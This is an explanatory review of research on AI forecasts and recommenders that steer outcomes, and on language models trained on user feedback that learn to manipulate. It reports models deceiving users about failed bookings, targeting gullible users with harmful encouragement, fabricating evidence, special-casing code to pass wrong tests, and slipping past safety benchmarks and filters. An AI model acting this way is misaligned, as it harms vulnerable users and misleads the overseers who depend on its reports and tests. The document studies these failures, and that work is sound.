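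They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, scoring forecasts with a version of squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was more than 0.138. These worlds were linear and random, so the results indicate only that the problem is not limited to hand-picked examples.

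Self-consistency would not be enough anyway. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true at the announced rate, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An honest forecaster scored on squared error would therefore be indifferent between announcing 10%, which leaves the bank probably safe, and 90%, which leaves it probably ruined.

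One apparent solution is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this can make an honest forecast possible where none existed. Suppose a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and therefore many cases. Either forecast would be wrong, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whether or not people distance.

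The forecaster can still gain by lying about the option nobody takes. In an adapted version of one of their examples, an office manager asks an assistant which of two suppliers will deliver on time. The first has a 50% chance and the second has a 25% chance. If the assistant reports these chances truthfully, the manager picks the first, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first, the manager picks the second, and the error falls to about 0.19, because a delivery that will probably be late is easier to forecast. The manager gets the worse supplier, and nobody discovers the lie because the assistant's forecast for that supplier was correct and the false forecast was for the one not chosen.

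Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One of their solutions is to estimate the uncertainty term and subtract it. In the table above, that leaves only the third column, where 50% scores 0 and the extremes score 0.01, so the honest forecast gets the best score. But estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a bill may come to a vote only once.

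*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more forecasters compete instead. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. Pushing the manager towards the more predictable supplier raises all their accuracy scores equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind reward honesty while letting the user always take the best option. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, a model without this protection became more accurate about the actions the user took and less accurate about the others, and the user's results stopped improving. The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information.

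### Present, revealed and pursued

In that experiment, Hudson deliberately let training take account of how forecasts affected the user's choice. Ordinary training instead treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast closer to it. Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Something other than the usual training step, such as competition between companies, might select for steering. Or a model trained on historical data might behave differently once it is in use and its forecasts have effects.

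Krueger and colleagues split the question of whether a system has an incentive into three. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. The incentive stays hidden if training never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's users. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may fail to pursue it because the connection is too hard to learn. The path test detects only whether an incentive could be present.

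Krueger and colleagues built tests to find out which training methods reveal incentives. The tests are so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers at every step, the lever and the target, both with a mean of zero. The lever always has a variance of 1. The target has a variance of σ², or zero if the program's last prediction for the lever was above 0.5.

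The honest prediction is 0 for both. Its expected squared errors add up to

1 + σ²

A program that predicts just over 0.5 for the lever makes that prediction worse by 0.5² = 0.25, but the target then becomes perfectly predictable. Once the effect has set in, each step costs

1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25

So steering reduces the overall error when σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, it cuts the error from 2 to 1.25. The reduction comes one step after the prediction, and at the prediction step itself, steering only adds 0.25 to the error.

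Ordinary training passed the test. Each adjustment reduces the current error, which moves the lever prediction towards 0. The adjustment does not depend on the later benefit.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. Several copies of the program train side by side, and at intervals the software replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs now often failed. A copy whose lever prediction has drifted above 0.5 scores about 1.25 when the software compares the copies, while copies that have not drifted score about 1 + σ², so the software duplicates the one that drifted. The loss function had not changed, so a team could introduce this failure while trying only to find a better learning rate.

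Failure was more likely when the software compared the copies more often or the population was larger. It happened even when the software compared them after every step, so a longer horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues think it happens because a copy that is steering now was probably steering a moment ago, and so is probably already benefiting from having done so.

Their second test supports this. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The agent's discount factor is zero, so only the immediate reward counts and it should defect. Yet with Q-learning, the method behind the polarizing news recommender, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it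 mostly observed cooperation earning 0 and defection earning −0.5, and its value estimates for the two actions became about equal. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't prove that a system ignores future rewards.

Selection of this kind also happens outside training software. A company does something similar by hand, with a one-month horizon, when it runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most clicks at the end of the month.

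### Simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service whose recommender learns only to predict clicks. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. Users also come back more or less often depending on whether they like what they see.

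Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and it changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually remained. Comparing recommenders at the same accuracy gives a more careful picture. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused *less* change than ordinary training, and only above that did it cause more. Weak recommenders apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a test on a small early model could miss steering that appears in a better one. (Moving recommenders between copies of the service, a remedy that had worked in the two simple tests, did not work here.)

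Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed recommenders to influence their loyalty. To remove the incentive to change interests, they scored recommenders as if interests had developed without them. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topic more often, so it speeds up the drift whether or not it has an incentive to change interests. Users' interests in this simulation are therefore not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

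*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures the loss from such a change by scoring the same recommendations against different versions of the user. A recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences its users ended up with, −0.08 by the preferences they started with, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. A recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 by the same three measures. A company that measured only current engagement would choose the first recommender. The gap between 7.49 and −0.08 is like the gap between the converted Bob's rating and the original Bob's, and a developer can calculate it in a simulation before release.

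All of these results depend on how the researchers decided the simulated users would respond. Krueger and colleagues say that they built the shifts in, and that their finding concerns how much the training method adds. Newer simulations replace the hand-written rule with a language model. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen, then lets different kinds of recommender learn from the clicks. These users may behave more like people, but there is no explicit rule for how an article changes their interests. A developer who wants to draw the arrow from articles to opinions therefore has to measure that effect in the simulated users first, then check it against real ones.

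## Testing what models learn when people's reactions are the reward

A causal diagram can show that an objective might reward manipulation, and a simulation can show that a simple learner would find the reward. To learn whether a language model would also find it, researchers have to train one on people's reactions and compare its behaviour before and after training. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this tests whether the model *pursues* the incentive.

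### Thumbs up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that later ones build on. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment, each only one or two turns long. The ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The model was then trained to produce more replies like those in the top ten and fewer like those in the bottom ten, and the updated model was used in the next round.

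In therapy talk, one of the four settings, users describe a temptation and want encouragement to give in to it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, is thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to buy more cards. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, the model has a tool for reserving flights or restaurant tables, but the tool always fails and the user can't see the error message. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if the failed attempt had never happened, or to talk the user out of booking.

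In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model's reward therefore depended on what users did as well as what they thought of the reply. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

In the political setting, the model inferred the user's opinion from a question. It often agreed with users even before training, and training extended this agreement to the most extreme views.

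The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### Two users in a hundred

In the experiments described so far, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then tested therapy conversations with a mix of gullible users, who approved of encouragement, and independent users, who approved of sound advice. The model received a short note about each user, including character traits. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model encouraged those users to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

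Some invented ratings show why targeting pays. Suppose that encouragement gets a 9 from a gullible user and a 2 from anyone else, while sound advice gets a 4 and an 8. If the chance that a given user is gullible is p, encouragement earns more when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which means p must be above 6/11, or about 55%. A model that can't tell users apart should therefore give everyone sound advice when 2% are gullible. But a model that can identify the gullible ones gains 5 points on each of them, however rare they are. With a 2% base rate, a cue raises p above 55% if it is about 59 times as common among gullible users as among the rest. The notes provided such a cue, because the researchers wrote them so that every gullible user seemed easily led.

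The model can also learn to target gullible users from a cue that doesn't mention gullibility. In another run, gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because a note calling someone gullible also prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart from their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others, so imperfect targeting also harmed people who would not have rewarded the behavior.

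In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gullible users matters more than their proportion. By analogy, a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data.

### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and another checks whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The models often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gullible users showed no difference. The tests contain no gullible users with gambling problems, so they never triggered the behaviour.

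Adding safety examples to the training data made the tests still less informative. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harm in therapy conversations fell only slightly, but the benchmark scores improved. A developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the model learned to discourage users instead of lying to them about bookings. For instance, it told someone who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. GPT-4o-mini let this through, even though the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

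In therapy talk, the filter recognized harmful conversations well, but the model still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly everything the model wrote. The forum post suggests that slightly more encouraging replies got higher ratings even among the conversations that passed, and that training extrapolated from this difference. If so, a developer can't make a dataset safe just by deleting its worst examples.

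In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), a talk on these experiments, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because a filter removes one behaviour while the incentive remains. Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable check either. Training never used written reasoning, but when the researchers later asked for it, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug.

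### Competing for customers, voters and clicks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used competition instead of ratings as the reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and instructed them to stay truthful. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post about a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the versions, and the model trained on the one the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories in each setting. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault, with the relative change in brackets.

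| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
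| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase, but the relative figures make small changes look large. The 188.6% rise means about three more false posts in every hundred. One false post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation means about five more pitches in 1,024 misrepresented the product. Training hardly helped Qwen sell, since the trained model beat the original in only 50.08% of contests.

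Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its share of wins rose by more than two percentage points, so competition doesn't always favour falsehood. But Llama's disinformation rate started much higher than Qwen's and remained higher.

The paper's summary pairs some figures from different runs. It lists a 4.9% gain in vote share, which comes from Llama, beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which comes from Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, so vote share and disinformation did increase together, but the summary is a poor guide to how much one rose relative to the other.

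How El and Zou described the simulated audience also affected the results. When they described people by age, education and income instead of giving them biographies, populism and misrepresentation again rose, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This was close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the simulated shoppers predicted real people's preferences well. The result doesn't show that people were persuaded by misrepresentation, because GPT-4o found it in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Most of the descriptions that people preferred were probably accurate.

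### Larger models and a stubborn juror

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, a range that helps show whether larger models resist these incentives. They adapted three of the four settings from 2024, and half of the users were gullible. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies were to gullible users than to the others.

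Larger models had a smaller gap in therapy talk (rank correlation between size and gap of −0.84) but a bigger gap in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings.

The difference between therapy and advice seems to come from the prompts. In therapy talk, the prompt describes the model as a therapist and the user as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model is an ordinary chatbot and must infer from a user's tone that they want approval. Giving the advice chatbot a therapist's role was enough to remove the positive correlation with model size. The results came close to those in therapy talk only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in tone. Larger models apparently respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting hints.

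Safety training also made a difference. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training did about as badly in therapy talk as the smallest chat models. But models that behaved well at the start did not always do so later. Three Qwen models all began therapy talk with a gap of zero, and the smallest of the three ended up worse than two even smaller models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict the outcome. A sycophancy benchmark did predict it in the advice setting, where the model has to guess what the user wants to hear.

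The training method may affect the risk too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply the model rarely produces would seldom enter training. The 2024 method picked the ten best conversations out of 160, which gives a rare but popular reply a better chance of entering training.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models for persuasion directly. The model acts as the prosecutor in a historical trial from London's Old Bailey and has three turns to convince a simulated juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

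belief in conviction after the third turn − belief at the start

The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication easier to identify than in an open debate. When the juror's belief started at 0.1, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the average shift it produced in that belief from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts. The reward did not distinguish between honest tactics and fabrication, so training could favour whichever was easier to find.

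Some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deception. When the researchers asked the models whether invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. Extra training taught the models to spot invented claims almost perfectly, but they still used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalizing those tactics reduced them but made the models somewhat less persuasive. One weakness of the study is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and identified the fabrications.

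Neither study trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to the most capable systems. Wei and colleagues cite a test from July 2026 in which Anthropic's far stronger Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics when negotiating with suppliers. That test used a finished model, so it can't show which part of training was responsible for the tactics.

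### The same drift without training

A model can also drift towards whatever gets a reaction even if its weights don't change. Suppose an agent runs a shop's social media account. Its prompt contains its earlier posts, the number of likes each one got, and an instruction to do better. A plain post gets 40 likes, a mildly angry one gets 70, and one that hints at a scandal gets 120. The agent writes its next post in the style of the third. After a few weeks it may be inventing scandals, although the developer never trained it to do so.

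Since 2024, researchers have called this in-context reward hacking. It resembles training, except that the record of what worked is in the prompt instead of the weights.

*COBALT* (2026) examines the problem in programming. A model writes a program, sees the results of some tests and revises its code. Some of the tests are wrong, and the model can't change them, so it has to keep correct code even when that code fails a test. If a test expects the average of 2 and 4 to be 5, for example, the model can pass by adding a special case for those two numbers. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong tests. Training on examples with wrong tests reduced some of these behaviours but did not eliminate the problem. An assistant faces the same kind of pressure when a user gives a thumbs down to an accurate but unwelcome answer.

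Testing a model with single messages will not reveal this drift, because it takes several rounds of feedback to develop. Clearing the prompt removes the drift unless the agent has saved what worked in longer-term memory.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a real product, ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

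The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

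Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive reaction. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI promised to add some that do. The 2024 experiments suggest that such evaluations will help with general flattery but could miss behaviour that only certain users trigger. The trial with users had a more basic flaw, because it measured whether people liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had trained it to achieve.

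OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret replies they liked at first, but a longer horizon also increases the reward a system can get from changing the person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. Users who grow dependent on a chatbot raise those rates, as satisfied users do.

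### Were the simulated users too gullible?

The researchers in the 2024 study created the gullible users themselves, as Carroll says in the talk. A critic could say that the model found gullible users only because the researchers had included them.

Williams and colleagues respond that only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback. Some people reward replies that confirm what they already think. Others rate a reply before its consequences appear, or can't see what the agent has done. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, and 2% of that is ten million. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation *can* emerge in plausible settings, and don't claim to know how often it would.

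The reply is strongest for booking, because even users who aren't gullible would be pleased to hear that a reservation had gone through if they couldn't see the error message. A real tool, however, would not fail every time. The reply is weakest for advice, where the simulation rewarded people for harmful choices, as the researchers acknowledge. For therapy talk, its strength depends a lot on how clearly the notes identified the gullible users. Real conversations would usually give weaker clues, so targeting would probably be less precise.

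A sceptical audience does not necessarily prevent fabrication. In the Old Bailey experiment, 73% of trials contained fabrications after training with a neutral juror, and nearly all did after training with a stubborn one. The stubborn juror was hard to persuade, but the prosecutor still tended to persuade it more by making things up. Prevention depends on whether the audience can check what it is told and penalize falsehoods.

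The best direct evidence from real users comes from a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They then used this reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

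In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more hearts. Its tone became more positive and bubbly. Training for hearts could also make the model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat, and the reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals because people seldom reward a refusal.

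This is much milder than what happened in the simulations, but it does show that a large model picks up on quirks in real people's reactions when those reactions are part of its reward. However, the published results are averages over very many conversations, so harm to a small group of vulnerable users would barely affect them. To look for such harm, researchers would have to train a model on real users' feedback and then examine how it treats the most vulnerable. Williams and colleagues considered doing this in their own settings but judged it would be very costly and might be unethical.

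## Measuring how often models manipulate people and how well it works

Experiments with simulated users can show what a model learns to do, but not whether that behavior would work on real people. Testing this requires trials in which people talk to a model that is trying to change their minds. Evaluators measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

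A model can try to manipulate people often but rarely succeed, or the reverse. Suppose model A uses manipulative tactics in 1% of its conversations and changes the person's decision in half of those. Model B uses them in 40% of its conversations but changes the person's decision in only 1% of those. Over 1,000 conversations, A changes five decisions and B changes four, even though B's transcripts look much worse.

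### Designing a trial with people

Say a developer wants to know whether an assistant could talk people into a risky investment. Researchers ask each participant how much of $1,000 they would put into a risky fund, let them talk to the assistant, and ask again. The change between the two answers means little by itself, because people also change their answers after thinking for ten minutes. So the researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that doesn't talk to the assistant. If the average share in the risky fund rises from 40% to 55% with the assistant and from 40% to 48% without it, the assistant's effect is

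(55 − 40) − (48 − 40) = 7 percentage points

The 7 points measure different things depending on the control group. If the control group gets no information, they measure the total effect of the conversation. If it reads a leaflet with the same slant, they measure how much more effect the conversation has than the leaflet. If it talks to the same model without the hidden aim, they measure the effect of that aim. Most of the trials below have only one of these control groups, so their effect sizes are hard to compare.

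Researchers usually give the model its hidden aim through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the participant never sees. The trial therefore measures what a model can do when told to, not how often it would develop such an aim by itself.

The last ingredient is a choice that costs the participant something, since moving a slider is free and people may do it out of politeness. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet donations were about the same in all three groups. Asking people whether an adviser was convincing is evidently a poor substitute for watching what they do. (The result doesn't show that the advice had no effect on individuals. An adviser can talk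 one person into giving and another out of it, which leaves the average where it was.)

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model includes most of these elements. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

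Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups then talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over cards with short, slanted arguments on them. Under *explicit steering*, the system prompt gave Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, the prompt gave Gemini the goal without mentioning tactics, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent facts.

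Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning organization. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a bonus on their investment plan. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The organizations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

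The researchers counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as *flipped* if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. They reported results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means two groups have the same odds.

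The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts. The odds ratio relative to the cards is in brackets, and an asterisk marks a difference from the cards that was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 46.8% | 55.1% (1.39) | 56.2% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31.5% | 45.7% (1.83) | about 49% (2.10) |
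| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 33.6% | 38.8% (1.25) | 40.3% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12.1% | 14.6% (1.25)* | 14.7% (1.25)* |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 16.8% | 41.7% (3.53) | 49.1% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35.2% | 62.3% (3.05) | 65.1% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% (1.16)* | 19.7% (1.20)* |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% (1.38) | 62.3% (1.52) |
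| Health: belief strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% (0.73) | 58.7% (1.04)* |
| Health: belief flipped | 46.3% | 40.7% (0.79)* | 55.1% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% (1.05)* | 21.4% (1.07)* |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% (1.02)* | 11.0% (1.16)* |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the odds ratio of 4.76 for finance is high largely because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's belief. Under explicit steering, 49% of eligible participants in finance strengthened their belief, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance does have the highest share of flipped beliefs, which supports the ranking, but the ranking also depends partly on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually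 persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because of its safety training on medical topics.

Actions changed less than beliefs. In finance, explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs by 30 percentage points and the share of people who staked their bonus by 10 points. The rise in donations, from 12.1% to 14.7%, could be chance. But the trial is weak evidence that donations didn't change, because it had about 1,200 people per group and would have needed around 2,700 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

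The paper compares how often participants in each country had each outcome, with the AI and card groups pooled, but gives no odds ratios by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because the card readers are included, these differences could reflect how people in each country respond to requests in general, and they don't establish that Gemini was better at influencing people in India than in the UK or the US. They are still a reason not to assume that a result from British participants holds in India.

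### More tactics, similar results

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming another group. They found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

The rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, this comparison is the paper's best evidence that frequent manipulation doesn't reliably mean successful manipulation. In finance and health, however, explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs than non-explicit steering.

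In the same paper, participants were less likely to end up agreeing with Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the difference. Appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when somebody was already resisting.

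The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on harder ones. On a small sample of the hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though the experts agreed even less with laypeople. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for a fair amount of error to explain, but both figures are approximate.

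### Advisers with a hidden aim

A different design compares an adviser with a hidden aim to one without. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants three decisions each, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a fight with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden aim, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

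The study appeared in the journal PNAS in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the hidden aim was a score. The adviser got 100 points if the user ended up with the option it was promoting, 50 for another inferior option and 0 for the best one. In the published results, the two advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of users preferring an inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight. The share of users who preferred one rose by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional decisions.

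Odds are easy to misread because they rise faster than frequency. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreports a five- to eightfold increase in the odds of choosing a worse option as people choosing worse options five to eight times more often. The earlier preprint counts switches to a worse option. In its emotional scenarios, people switched in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser and 42.3% with the second adviser. The odds of switching were five times as high with the second adviser, but switches were only about 3.3 times as common.

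Most participants still called the advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% said this of the second adviser, 78.9% of the third and 97.5% of the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5%, 75.6% and 87.2%. A company that checked its adviser with a satisfaction survey could easily miss the problem.

The psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser easier to spot. In the preprint's financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the third adviser without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the second.

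The main weakness, apart from the hypothetical decisions, is that every participant got advice from an AI. In the preprint, the neutral adviser moved people to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the second adviser. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from help that the second adviser withheld, and measuring that part would require a group that got no advice.

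Expertise seems to offer little protection against manipulation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymized cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of instructions, one steering towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the first and 49% with the second. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the second, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. Clinical experience had no clear protective effect. No patient was at risk, so the physicians may have been less careful than on a ward, but the difference between the two rates is large.

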